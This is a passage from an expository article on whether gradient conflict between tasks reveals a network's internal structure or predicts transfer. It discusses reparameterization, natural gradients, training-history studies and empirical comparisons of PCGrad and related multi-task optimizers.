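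This network's cosine can also change during training while the conflict over the bias stays the same. Suppose s is already 2 when training begins, while a and b are 0. The gradients are then (−2, 0, 1) and (0, −5, −1), and the cosine is only about −0.09. As the subnetworks learn, the first two entries shrink to zero and the cosine falls to −1. A researcher plotting the cosine would see conflict grow more than tenfold, even though the inner product was −1 throughout. The cosine changed only because the gradients shrank in weights that the tasks did not share.

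Large networks have small sets of weights that affect everything passing through them, such as those in layer normalization, which mattered so much in Cai and colleagues' gradient surgery. The example of a single shared bias is therefore less contrived than it may seem, even though a designer could give each task its own.

### One function, different gradients

A reparameterization changes a network's weights but leaves its output for every input exactly the same. If conflict were a property of what a network computes, a reparameterization could not affect it. A network with three weights is enough to show that it can:

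f(x) = v·ReLU(u·x)

The network outputs v · ReLU(u · x), where the input x is a pair of numbers, u is a pair of weights, and v is a single weight. ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Task A has the input x_A = (2, −1), task B has the input x_B = (−1, 2), and both have a target of 0. With u = (1, 1) and v = 1, the network outputs 1 for both inputs, so each task has an error of 1.

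We now replace u by 2u and v by v/2. Doubling u doubles the ReLU's output for every input, and halving v cancels the doubling. The table gives the gradients of half the squared error for both versions, with the two entries for u first and the entry for v last.

| Weights | g_A | g_B | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 1), v = 1 | (2, −1, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) | −3 | −0.5 |
| u = (2, 2), v = 1/2 | (1, −0.5, 2) | (−0.5, 1, 2) | 3 | about 0.57 |

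The two versions compute the same function with the same hidden unit, and removing that unit reduces both tasks' outputs to zero in either version. Even so, the two tasks' gradients clearly conflict in one version and clearly agree in the other.

The difference affects training. Each loss starts at 0.5. A step on task A alone, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises B's loss to about 0.79 in the original version and lowers it to about 0.22 in the rewritten one. So the cosine correctly describes what will happen next in each version, but it doesn't describe anything the two versions have in common.

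Multiplying u by any positive number k and dividing v by k also leaves the function unchanged, and gives a cosine of (k⁴ − 4)/(k⁴ + 5), which can take any value between −0.8 and 1 depending on k. The inner product is the sum of a part from u and a part from v, and rescaling divides the first by k² and multiplies the second by k². The sign can flip here because the tasks conflict in u and agree in v. If they conflicted in both, rescaling could change the strength of the conflict but not turn it into agreement.

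Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested how much this kind of rewriting matters in trained models. Each attention head in a transformer computes how much one word should draw on another by comparing a "query" with a "key". Only the product of the query and key weights affects the result. Multiplying a head's query weights by a number greater than 1 and dividing its key weights by the same number therefore leaves the output unchanged, but it shrinks the query weights' gradient and enlarges the key weights' gradient. Kim rewrote models in this way, checked that their predictions had not changed, and then tested whether decisions based on the size of the gradients had changed.

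Engineers make such decisions when they prune a model, which means removing the components that seem to matter least. Kim proved that a ranking of components by raw gradient size can come out in any order. The theorem applies if each component consists of a pair of factors that can be rescaled in opposite directions without changing the function, if each pair can be rescaled independently, and if both factors in every pair have nonzero gradients. Rescaling a pair by k then gives it a squared gradient size of the form pk² + q/k², where p and q are positive, which has a minimum but no maximum. One can therefore produce any order by assigning the components scores in that order, all above the largest minimum, and solving for each k.

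In 66 tests on the attention layers of language classifiers, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after rewriting. The median overlap was one head out of three. The most striking result came from an ELECTRA model that classifies the sentiment of sentences with 95.18% accuracy. Kim removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from the original and from a rewritten copy that made identical predictions. The two lists of removed heads differed in only four heads, but accuracy fell to 50.92%, close to guessing, in the original and only to 94.84% in the copy.

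That gap was the largest in 14 such comparisons, and it came from deliberately severe rescaling, with factors from 0.125 to 10. Kim also measured the imbalance already present in eight public models and found that factors between 0.837 and 1.077 would remove it. The imbalance did not grow noticeably when Kim trained a model for three epochs. With milder factors, between 0.5 and 2, the average overlap among the top three heads of one model was 0.787. Even so, mild rescaling produced a gap of almost 18 percentage points between pruned versions of a model that detects paraphrases. Engineers also rescale models for practical reasons, such as preparing them for storage at lower precision, so a gradient ranking may depend on earlier rescaling that nobody thought relevant.

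Kim concludes that such measurements are "not properties of the learned function at all". The study tests gradient sizes and the rankings based on them, not cosines between tasks. The three-weight example extends the point to cosines, and the same algebra applies to an attention head. The inner product of two tasks' gradients over the head's query and key weights is the sum of a query part and a key part, and rescaling changes the relative sizes of the two parts. If the tasks conflict in one part and agree in the other, some rescaling will reverse the sign of the whole inner product.

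The closest published evidence on cosines comes from attempts to escape conflict by moving the weights to a better starting point. *Symmetry Teleportation for Accelerated Optimization* (2022) moved networks to weights with the same loss but a larger gradient, so the loss then fell faster. *Continual Optimization with Symmetry Teleportation for Multi-Task Learning* (Zhou, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea to several tasks. Zhou, Meng and colleagues first compared training runs from different starting points, and often found a point without conflict at the same average loss as a point with it. Their method searches for such points during training when at least half of the tasks' gradients conflict with the average gradient, by looking for a change to the shared weights that leaves each task's loss nearly the same. After these moves, the task gradients were positively correlated in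 most cases.

This is weaker evidence than an exact rewriting would give. Two networks can have the same loss and make different mistakes, so a move that preserves the losses may change the function, and perhaps the internal structure. Still, Zhou and colleagues establish that the amount of conflict can differ greatly between networks that perform equally well.

### Natural gradients and function-space measures

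A defender of the inference can reply that these problems come from crude measurement. The ordinary gradient treats a change of 0.1 as equally large in every weight, even if one weight barely affects the output and another changes it a lot. The natural gradient instead measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's outputs, and function-space measures describe those changes directly.

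*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) gives the reply a mathematical basis. Every inner product relies on a metric, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Researchers usually leave the metric out because they assume the simplest one. If they write it down and convert it correctly whenever they change coordinates, the inner product stays the same.

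This guarantees consistency, but it doesn't determine which metric to start with. Someone who receives one of the two three-weight networks can't tell which is the original, and applying the simplest metric to each gives opposite answers. A metric based on outputs avoids this problem. But Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the standard one, the Fisher metric, isn't a valid metric in networks with more weights than they need, because it assigns zero length to some changes in the weights. The usual fix is to add a small correction, which weakens the metric's connection to the outputs.

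Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at the effect on the outputs. *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022) shows that, in overparameterized networks, the natural gradient can still depend on the parameterization when written as a list of weight changes. This dependence disappears when the list is translated into a change in the model itself, so the reply is correct about coordinates.

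The natural gradient doesn't answer the objection about locality, because it is still a slope at the current weights, even though it doesn't depend on the parameterization. *Accelerating Natural Gradient with Higher-Order Invariance* (2018) describes natural-gradient training as an approximation to an ideal path that is independent of the parameterization. That path consists of infinitely small steps, so real steps only approximate it.

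The three-weight network illustrates both points. Suppose we measure a step's size by the total change it makes to the outputs for x_A and x_B. The most efficient way to lower A's loss is then to change only A's output, because any change to B's output makes the step larger without helping A. Such a step exists because the network has three weights and only two outputs to control. A natural-gradient step on A therefore leaves B's loss unchanged to first order, and the cosine under this measure is zero in both versions, which removes the disagreement between −0.5 and 0.57. But two disjoint subnetworks would also give a cosine of zero, whereas this network has a single hidden unit that both tasks need.

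A measure based only on inputs and outputs would be even less useful for this purpose, because the one-circuit and two-circuit arithmetic networks would get the same score on it.

Kim tried several remedies, including rescaling each pair of factors to equal size before measuring the gradients. Pruning then removed the same heads from the original and rewritten models in all 14 comparisons. Kim notes that removing those heads can still harm accuracy, so a ranking can be consistent without being a good guide to which heads matter. Kim also tried removing each head in turn and measuring the change in the output. The top three heads by this measure were the same before and after rewriting in all 66 tests. This measure isn't limited to small steps, but it is an ablation rather than a gradient, and claims about internal structure already required that kind of evidence.

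### When conflict can still be evidence

These arguments show that nobody can deduce a network's structure from gradient conflict. They don't show that the two are unrelated in practice. The four small networks prove that every combination is possible, but they provide no information about how often each one occurs in real training. If conflict is more common in networks with separate parts, then observing it should raise the probability of separate parts:

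odds after seeing conflict = odds before × P(conflict | separate) / P(conflict | unified)

Suppose that, under a fixed method of measurement, 60% of networks with separate parts show conflict, compared with 30% of networks with a unified computation. Observing conflict would then double the odds that a network has separate parts, for example from even to two to one. If the percentages were reversed, it would halve the odds, and if they were equal, it would leave them unchanged. The dependence on coordinates doesn't prevent such a regularity. Kim's public models were all close to balanced, so networks with the same design and similar training may be comparable even though an engineer could rescale any of them.

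The ratio has to come from a separate premise about how training shapes networks. The case for separate parts assumes that competition leads training to give each task its own components, which would make the ratio greater than one. Zhang and Cheng's reading of gradients also assumes that the tasks' datasets have enough molecules in common.

*The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* suggests the opposite premise, that conflict is evidence against separate parts. In its simplest experiments, small networks learned pairs of logical tasks. Conflict was strongest in networks with three hidden neurons, which often failed to learn the two harder tasks together. The paper attributes this to a shortage of capacity, and suggests that larger models may have room for tasks to use independent sets of weights, which would bring their gradients closer to right angles. If so, conflict is a sign that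 tasks are crowded into the same components. However, the paper does not infer separation from weaker conflict, and the average cosine remained negative even in networks large enough to learn both tasks in every run. To choose between these premises, researchers would have to measure conflict in networks whose structure they had already established by ablation.

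## The view that training history explains internal structure

Even if gradient conflict is a poor guide to a network's structure, the rest of its training history may be a better one. *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 article by Naomi Saphra in The Gradient, argues for examining that history. Saphra compares researchers who look only at finished networks with naturalists before Darwin, who saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick and admired its hospitality. Without knowing how the behaviour arose, they couldn't tell that the cuckoo was exploiting the bird. Researchers who find a tidy pattern in a trained network can just as easily make up a purpose for it, and Saphra calls such explanations "just-so stories". She recommends repeating the analysis on checkpoints, copies of the network saved during training.

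Saphra's objection applies even to ablation. In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, she points out that a component can be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have been useful early in training and lost its function only after other components had adapted to its presence. Removing it then damages the finished network, even though the network no longer needs what it computes. Two tasks could therefore appear to share a mechanism that neither of them uses.

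Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and look like obvious building blocks. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), they emerge in the first few passes through the data, and ablating them then does more damage than ablating them later. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra said that networks perform better if researchers stop such neurons from developing. That seems to conflict with the 2023 study's finding that suppressing them early impairs learning. Either way, finding these neurons in a finished network is weak evidence that it depends on them.

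### Text classifiers that learn different strategies

Saphra's main example is *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a study she co-wrote about networks that learn the same task in different ways. The study compared many copies of BERT, a pre-trained language model, each trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the output layer. They scored similarly on ordinary test sentences but differently on sentences designed to catch shortcuts. For example, a network that only checks for shared words will wrongly judge that "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat".

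To see how two copies were related, Juneja and colleagues mixed their weights, θ_A and θ_B, in varying proportions:

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If the loss rises along the path between two networks, a barrier separates them. The copies fell into two clusters, with low barriers inside each cluster and high ones between them. Networks in one cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the other took account of syntax. Knowing a network's cluster therefore helped predict how it would handle unfamiliar sentences.

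The finished networks could not show why there were two clusters. Saphra worried that the networks in the worse cluster might just be learning more slowly and would join the better one with more training. Checkpoints from a similar task, recognizing duplicate questions, showed that this was at most part of the explanation. Some networks near the boundary did move to the better cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on.

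Reparameterization may be a problem here too. Reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights but not its function, so a barrier could separate two networks that work identically. Juneja and colleagues looked for reorderings within attention heads that would align the networks better. They found none, though they may have missed some. More seriously, they inferred each network's strategy from its answers and did not use ablation to check which components produced those answers.

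### Changing a component's development

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) went further by changing how a component develops. They studied BERT models learning to fill in missing words. Some attention heads in BERT link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Across 25 finished models, the strength of this pattern had no significant correlation with grammatical ability, which might suggest that the pattern was irrelevant.

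The training history suggested otherwise. The syntactic pattern appeared abruptly about 20,000 steps into training, and grammatical ability jumped soon afterwards. Chen and colleagues then trained models with a penalty for attending to grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 0.67 on a grammar test, compared with 0.74 for ordinary models. Because the penalty applied until the test, this comparison cannot show whether the pattern is needed only for learning or whenever the model runs.

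Temporary penalties are more informative about the effect of training history. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the syntactic pattern still formed. If they waited until much later, after the models had learned an alternative strategy, the pattern never rose suddenly as it usually does, although the harm to overall performance was limited. The earlier penalty therefore left a lasting difference in the models' attention, even though they went on to train with the ordinary loss.

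Training history can also make ablation more informative. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a study of how small language models disambiguate words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb". In the smallest model, certain attention heads began to link the ambiguous word to the neighbouring clue just as the model began to distinguish the meanings. Trott warns that this timing doesn't prove that the heads were responsible, so he and a colleague ablated them at every checkpoint. Ablation did no harm before the model could distinguish the meanings, but impaired that ability afterwards. The effect was weaker in larger models, where other heads could perform a similar function.

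### A science of training

*Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument from interpretability to AI research as a whole. Saphra is a co-author, so the paper partly develops her own view. It describes models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and proposes three tests of whether researchers understand training. Researchers should be able to predict a model's properties before training ends, correct a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the properties they want.

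Biderman and colleagues complain that most studies of internal circuits examine one model, often at one checkpoint. They cite a study of several checkpoints and model sizes in which the high-level mechanisms stayed consistent while the neurons involved fluctuated. If that is typical, a measure of neuron overlap between two tasks, such as Ding and colleagues' 51.5% for mathematics and question answering, may reflect one model at one checkpoint more than a stable mechanism.

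They also answer several objections. Engineers have made great progress without a theory of training, but Biderman and colleagues reply that fixes found by trial and error often fail in new settings. Some researchers think that networks are too complex to have such a theory. Biderman and colleagues reply that even approximate theories can make useful predictions. The best example is scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the computation used to train it. People who work on safety may object that they cannot wait for such theories. Biderman and colleagues accept that short-term fixes are often necessary, and want research on training to supplement them. They also concede that prediction isn't enough, because a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it.

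### What maze agents learn to value

Brown and Young's study of goals in reinforcement learning comes close to the first of these tests, since it predicts an agent's choices from a description of its training. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object, such as a red cross, in randomly generated mazes. Twelve agents each learned one goal, which combined one of three colours with one of four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from eight red or black objects, which produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108.

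Brown and Young then put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, including colours and shapes that had never been goals. Training on one goal at a time had not required the agents to choose between objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and modelled the choice between A and B as

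P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the held-out pairs. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with an unrewarded second object in the maze. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, though this alone doesn't show that any agent stores such scores internally.

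Preferences from the first stage often survived the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and held back its preference for the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the stages could therefore change the agent's preferences considerably, though Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

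### Latent policy gradients

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young devised a method called latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten latent variables (hidden quantities inferred from behaviour), written w, and simulates how training would change them. The method works as follows:

1. Describe each object by a list φ, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each feature it lacks. The object's value to the agent is v = φ·Sw, where S is a table of numbers that controls how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning one feature affects another.
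2. Start all ten latent variables at the same number. For the first training goal, calculate the probability p that the agent reaches it, which is 1/(1 + e^−v).
3. Move w by gradient ascent to increase p + τh(p). The term h(p) is largest when p is one half, so a larger τ represents an agent that pursues its goal less reliably. After 100 steps, repeat the process for the second goal, starting from where the first one left w.
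4. Use the final w to calculate the values of any two objects, and convert these into the probabilities that the agent reaches the first, the second or neither.
5. Compare the predictions with real choices, adjust S, τ and the starting number to improve them, and repeat.

The adjustable settings come to 57 numbers, which are the same for every agent. Only the simulated training differs from one agent to another.

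A simplified case shows how this reproduces the effects of training history. Suppose that features don't affect each other, all values start at zero, and τ is 0.5. Each stage stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ, or 2. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond to 1 each. A red cross now has a value of 1, so training on it adds 0.5 each to red and cross. The agent ends with red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5, whereas training only on the red cross would have left cross at 1. If the two-stage agent were offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it would choose the diamond about 51% of the time and the cross about 31%, even though its most recent goal was a cross.

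At the start of this example, the gradients for the two goals agree, because both raise the value of red. Yet training on the first goal reduces what the agent learns about crosses from the second goal. Someone who looked only for gradient conflict would miss this effect.

Brown and Young compared their method with simpler versions. The table gives the average prediction error. For the first column of results, they held out a quarter of the training sequences at a time. For the second, they fitted the method to agents with one training stage and predicted the choices of agents with two.

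| Method | Held-out training sequences | Two-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| No effects between features | 0.179 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Using only the last stage gave poor results, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. But a version of the method that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method on held-out sequences. Most of the predictable variation came from which goals an agent had trained on. The order of those goals added little on average, though it had a large effect in particular cases.

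The method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs when fitted to all the data, but in 79.03% when Brown and Young counted only episodes in which the agent reached an object. Each training sequence had only one random seed. Juneja and colleagues' clusters show how much seeds can matter, so the results for individual agents are less reliable than the averages.

Latent policy gradients predict behaviour but don't identify the mechanism that produces it. An agent that likes both blue diamonds and red crosses might have a single navigation routine that heads for whatever has the highest value, or a separate routine for each kind of object. If two agents differed in this way but made the same choices, the method would describe them identically.

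### A cause of structure and a measure of it

Juneja and colleagues compared whole networks and their checkpoints, Chen and colleagues changed what could develop during training, and Brown and Young simulated a sequence of goals. Their results contradict the claim that training history has nothing to do with the finished network, but not the weaker claim that the number of mechanisms in a network cannot be inferred from a negative inner product. Training can cause structure even where gradient conflict is a poor measure of that structure.

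An account of training can still use inner products. In Brown and Young's method, the effect of one goal on the value of another object depends on an inner product between gradients with respect to w. But the method keeps the size of each effect and accumulates the effects over training. It also infers w from behaviour, so rescaling an agent's weights without changing its choices would not alter the prediction.

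*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes TracIn, which applies the first-order rule to a real network's training history. At each of several checkpoints, TracIn takes the inner product of a training example's gradient and a test example's gradient and multiplies it by the learning rate. The sum of the results estimates how much the training example helped lower the test example's loss. Dependence on the parameterization matters less here, because the aim is to explain a particular run, which used particular weights. But TracIn attributes a change in the loss to training examples, and either one mechanism or two could produce the same change.

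*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) provides more direct evidence that training history affects a network's internals. Mutlu trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten digits. Both networks in a pair started with identical weights, but one learned the digits 0 to 4 first and the other learned 5 to 9 first. After learning the remaining digits, both trained on all ten, using the same examples in the same order. In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy and ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

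The matched pairs' internal representations remained different. On a scale where zero means equivalent representations of the images, the pairs averaged 0.139. In a longer experiment, five pairs averaged 0.190 after 50,000 steps of identical training. Ordinary randomness can also make networks diverge, so a useful control would be pairs that learned the digits in the same order but saw the examples in a different sequence. The measure also doesn't show which components the networks rely on, because it compares patterns of activity. New output layers trained on either network's representations did almost equally well when they had enough examples, so the difference may not mean that the networks divide the task differently among their components.

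Gradient conflict could be one of the causes of structure. In the earlier arithmetic example, the conflict between addition and subtraction would help cause whichever solution the network found, but researchers could not tell from the conflict which solution it was. To find out whether conflict has such effects in practice, they would have to change the amount of conflict during training and then examine the components that form. Studies of emerging modules and merging language representations have begun to do this.

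## Whether gradient conflict predicts how tasks finally affect each other

Final performance is much easier to measure than internal structure, so it is a good preliminary test. Methods such as PCGrad are based on the idea that gradient conflict causes negative transfer. If so, tasks that conflict more should gain less from joint training, or lose more. Most studies that checked this found a weak relationship or none.

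### Tests on image models, 2023 and 2024

*ForkMerge* used DomainNet, a collection of pictures in six styles. The target task was to classify pictures in one style, either paintings or quick drawings. The other styles served as auxiliary tasks, used only to help the target. The experimenters repeatedly took a single joint training step from the same half-trained weights, varying how much the auxiliary tasks counted. The cosine between the target and auxiliary gradients was not strongly related to the change in the target's validation accuracy. Some of the largest drops in accuracy occurred when the gradients agreed closely.

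They then replaced the auxiliary tasks with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers add to most training runs. Its gradient can conflict with the target task's gradient and still improve performance on the target task. But the experiment covered only one step in the middle of training and did not compare finished networks, so it is better evidence about interference than about transfer.

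Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, tracked gradient conflict through complete training runs on four image datasets, using models of several widths and depths. For each pass through the data, they measured the share of task pairs whose gradients had a negative cosine. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 attributes to recognize, a very high share typically coincided with poor performance, as in early training. Conflict became more common again towards the end of training, but the loss kept falling and the late rise did not harm the final models.

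Such a late rise is expected because the task gradients increasingly cancel as training approaches a stationary point of the combined loss. Sampling noise may add to the rise, since about half of all gradient pairs would have a negative cosine if independent noise dominated the gradients.

Royer and colleagues also found that larger models tended to gain more from joint training, and that increasing model size sometimes turned a loss into a gain. Yet model size had little effect on the share of conflicting pairs. On Taskonomy, a set of indoor scenes with tasks such as estimating depth, that share varied about 27 times as much across learning rates as across model widths, though the exact ratio depends on how widely they varied each setting.

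In one of their results, however, the quick drawings in DomainNet stood out from the other styles both in how often their gradients conflicted and in how joint training affected performance. Conflict may therefore be informative when one task is very unlike the rest.

Mueller and colleagues (2024) studied when transfer between tasks appears during training. They split a set of small images of clothing into two halves, treated each half as a task, and made a third task by randomly shuffling the labels of the second half. Test accuracy on the first task rose when it was trained with the second task and fell when it was trained with the shuffled one. Both effects were visible while the training loss was still more than a thousand times its final value, and they lasted for the rest of training. In four other settings, tasks with large positive or negative transfer also showed it early, so conflict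 near the end of training can't have started the transfer.

Mueller and colleagues then varied the amount of conflict by training three of the 20 classification tasks in CIFAR-100, each with randomly selected other tasks, in groups of two to twenty. More conflict with the combined gradient was associated with worse optimization, including greater sharpness (how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly), but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. The group with the lowest gradient similarity gave the best accuracy on distinguishing types of fish.

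Their measure could hide a real relationship. The combined gradient includes the target task's own gradient, which makes up a smaller share of the sum as tasks are added, so the cosine between the two falls even without any conflict. If T task gradients have equal length and are at right angles to each other, each has a cosine of 1/√T with their sum, which is 0.71 for two tasks and 0.22 for twenty. Some of the variation in measured conflict may therefore have come from differences in the number of tasks.

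In *Robust Analysis of Multi-Task Learning on a Complex Vision System* (2024), Mao, Chen and colleagues compared training methods instead of tasks. They trained a vision system for robotic grasping with 21 methods, ranked the methods by how well the gradients agreed near the end of training, and compared that ranking with the methods' rankings on six test scores. On their scale, 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings are identical or exactly reversed. The results ranged from 0.505 to 0.643, so even the strongest relationship was weak. Because the scale treats a match and a reversal alike, the results don't show whether less conflict went with better or worse scores.

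### How conflict can improve performance

*ForkMerge* explains the benefit of some conflict as regularization, which means limiting how closely a network fits its training examples. A network that fits the accidental details of those examples as well as their general patterns does worse on new data. An auxiliary task that limits this may slow training on the target task but still improve its final score.

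Complete gradient conflict can accompany the best possible result on unseen data, even in a network with one weight, c. Suppose the best value of c for unseen data is 2, but the best value for a small, unrepresentative training set is 3. The training loss is ½(c − 3)² and the loss on unseen data is ½(c − 2)². Training on this task alone ends at c = 3, where the loss on unseen data is 0.5. With an added penalty of 0.25c², training ends at c = 2, where the loss on unseen data is zero. At that point the task gradient is −1 and the penalty's gradient is +1, so they are exactly opposed.

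The first-order rule still holds in this example if we apply it to the loss on unseen data. At c = 2.5, the gradient of the training loss is −0.5, the gradient of the loss on unseen data is +0.5, and the penalty's gradient is +1.25. The penalty's gradient conflicts with the training gradient but agrees with the gradient on unseen data, which is the one that matters for transfer. The cosine between two training gradients cannot show whether a task is opposing the learning of a useful pattern or the fitting of an accident of the data.

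Royer and colleagues' results fit this account. Even when joint training did better than separate training on test data, it generally did no better on the training data.

Tasks can also harm each other without conflict in the usual sense. Kang (2025), in *Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction*, trained a network to predict the electrical resistivity and hardness of alloys and whether they form a glass. Joint training lowered the share of variation in hardness that the network explained from 0.832 to 0.694, but raised the share of glass-forming alloys it detected from 0.617 to 0.722. Kang partly blames gradients that were 66 to 75 degrees apart. Gradients less than 90 degrees apart have a positive cosine, however, so these do not conflict by the standard definition. The dataset also had 65 times as many resistivity measurements as hardness measurements, which is at least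 as plausible a cause.

### Optimizers that reduce conflict

If conflict causes negative transfer, removing it should improve final scores. In 2022, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues compared PCGrad and several other specialized optimizers with simply training on the sum of the task losses (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*). They tuned every method and gave each one standard regularization. No specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum on three image benchmarks or on Meta-World, where Yu and colleagues had tested PCGrad.

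Kurin and colleagues' results weaken one of the better pieces of evidence that conflict holds back learning. They believe the plain sum did so badly in Yu and colleagues' experiments because the rewards from different tasks were not on a common scale. When they put the rewards on a common scale and made training more stable in other ways, the plain sum performed on a par with PCGrad on ten tasks and was not significantly worse on fifty. Joshi and colleagues' later results on the fifty tasks support the same conclusion. A fifty-task run also took only about 15 hours with the plain sum, compared with more than a week with PCGrad.

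Kurin and colleagues also prove that PCGrad is equivalent to changing how much each task counts. When two gradients conflict, the projection multiplies B's gradient by

1 − cos(g_A, g_B) · ‖g_A‖ / ‖g_B‖

and A's by the same expression with A and B exchanged. In the earlier example with g_A = (30, 10) and g_B = (−1, 2), the multipliers are 1.01 for A and 3 for B. Adding 1.01g_A and 3g_B gives (27.3, 16.1), which is exactly the PCGrad step. An engineer who had never heard of gradient conflict could have taken that step by tripling the weight on task B. So when PCGrad helps, the reason may be that a neglected task now counts for more.

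With three or more tasks, PCGrad's random ordering also makes the multipliers partly random. Such noise often reduces overfitting, and the specialized optimizers did delay overfitting on CelebA, much as weight decay does. Kurin and colleagues also tested GradDrop, which discards gradient entries to reduce sign disagreements between tasks. Discarding entries regardless of sign worked about as well.

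The most recent comparison is more favourable to specialized optimizers. Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, argue that earlier critics used problems that were too easy. They found that the plain sum was enough for two similar tasks but fell behind on harder problems. The table gives the average change in performance compared with training a separate network for each task.

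| Problem | Plain sum | Fixed task weights | Best specialized optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying one digit and redrawing another | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Three tasks on street scenes | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Eleven properties of molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

For the middle column, Gama and Grassi took the task weights that a specialized optimizer had converged to and kept them fixed throughout a new run. Fixed weights can't be adjusted for conflict at particular steps, yet they nearly matched the best optimizer, so balance between the tasks seems to explain most of the improvement. Someone still has to find good weights first, and on the molecules some choices gave much worse and less stable results.

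Gama and Grassi link the need for specialized optimizers to conflict. They measured the average cosine between each task's gradient and the mean gradient. It was about 0.7 on the two-task problems where the plain sum did as well as the alternatives, 0.45 on the harder street-scene problems and 0.3 on the molecules. But this cosine falls as tasks are added, even when their gradients don't conflict. Gradients of equal length at right angles would give 0.71 for two tasks, 0.58 for the three street-scene tasks and 0.30 for the eleven molecule tasks. Only the street scenes fall clearly below that baseline, and either conflict or unequal gradient lengths could explain that gap. On the molecules, where joint training did by far the most damage, the cosine is what we would expect if the tasks did not conflict on average.

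In a similar two-task case, where a network had to redraw both digits, every method did about 20% worse than separate networks. The cosine was still about 0.7, which for two gradients of equal length means they were almost at right angles.

### How the amount of conflict depends on the setup

Researchers disagree about how model size affects gradient conflict. In *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025) trained single agents on many control tasks and varied the size of the critic. On nine humanoid movement tasks, conflict became less frequent and performance improved as the critic grew. Royer and colleagues had found that size had little effect on conflict in image models. Even in the critic, less conflict may not have caused the better performance, because the extra capacity could have produced both.

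A practitioner's write-up from June 2026 describes controls for several of these influences. The main task was to predict how strongly molecules activate a human receptor, with other molecular measurements as auxiliary tasks. Narrowing the shared network from 8.4 million weights to 67,000 raised the average cosine between the main and auxiliary gradients from 0.014 to 0.233 on the training set, but the cosine stayed near zero on held-out molecules at every width. An estimate of how related the tasks are based on the training-set cosine would therefore change with the network's width.

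The same write-up compares two encoders of equal width, one that takes a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds and one that takes it as a list of chemical fragments. The graph encoder's shared representation was more compressed, using about 109 independent directions compared with 155 for the fragment encoder. Its gradient overlap, ignoring sign, was also about seven times as large. These results are weak evidence because they are informal and come from few random seeds, typically three. If they hold up, they fit the suggestion in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* that conflict is a sign of crowding.

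### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The training method also affects how closely the weight changes from different tasks align. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science, logic puzzles and code. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce given answers, while reinforcement learning rewards it for good answers it writes itself. They trained on each subject separately and compared the resulting weight changes. The cosines between subjects were around 0.1 or larger for supervised fine-tuning, with some pairs opposed, and around 0.00001 for reinforcement learning.

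They then trained on all four subjects, either mixed together or one after another. The table gives the average relative change in accuracy from the original model.

| Method | Subjects mixed | One subject after another |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | +7.4% | −23.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | +12.6% | +24.9% |

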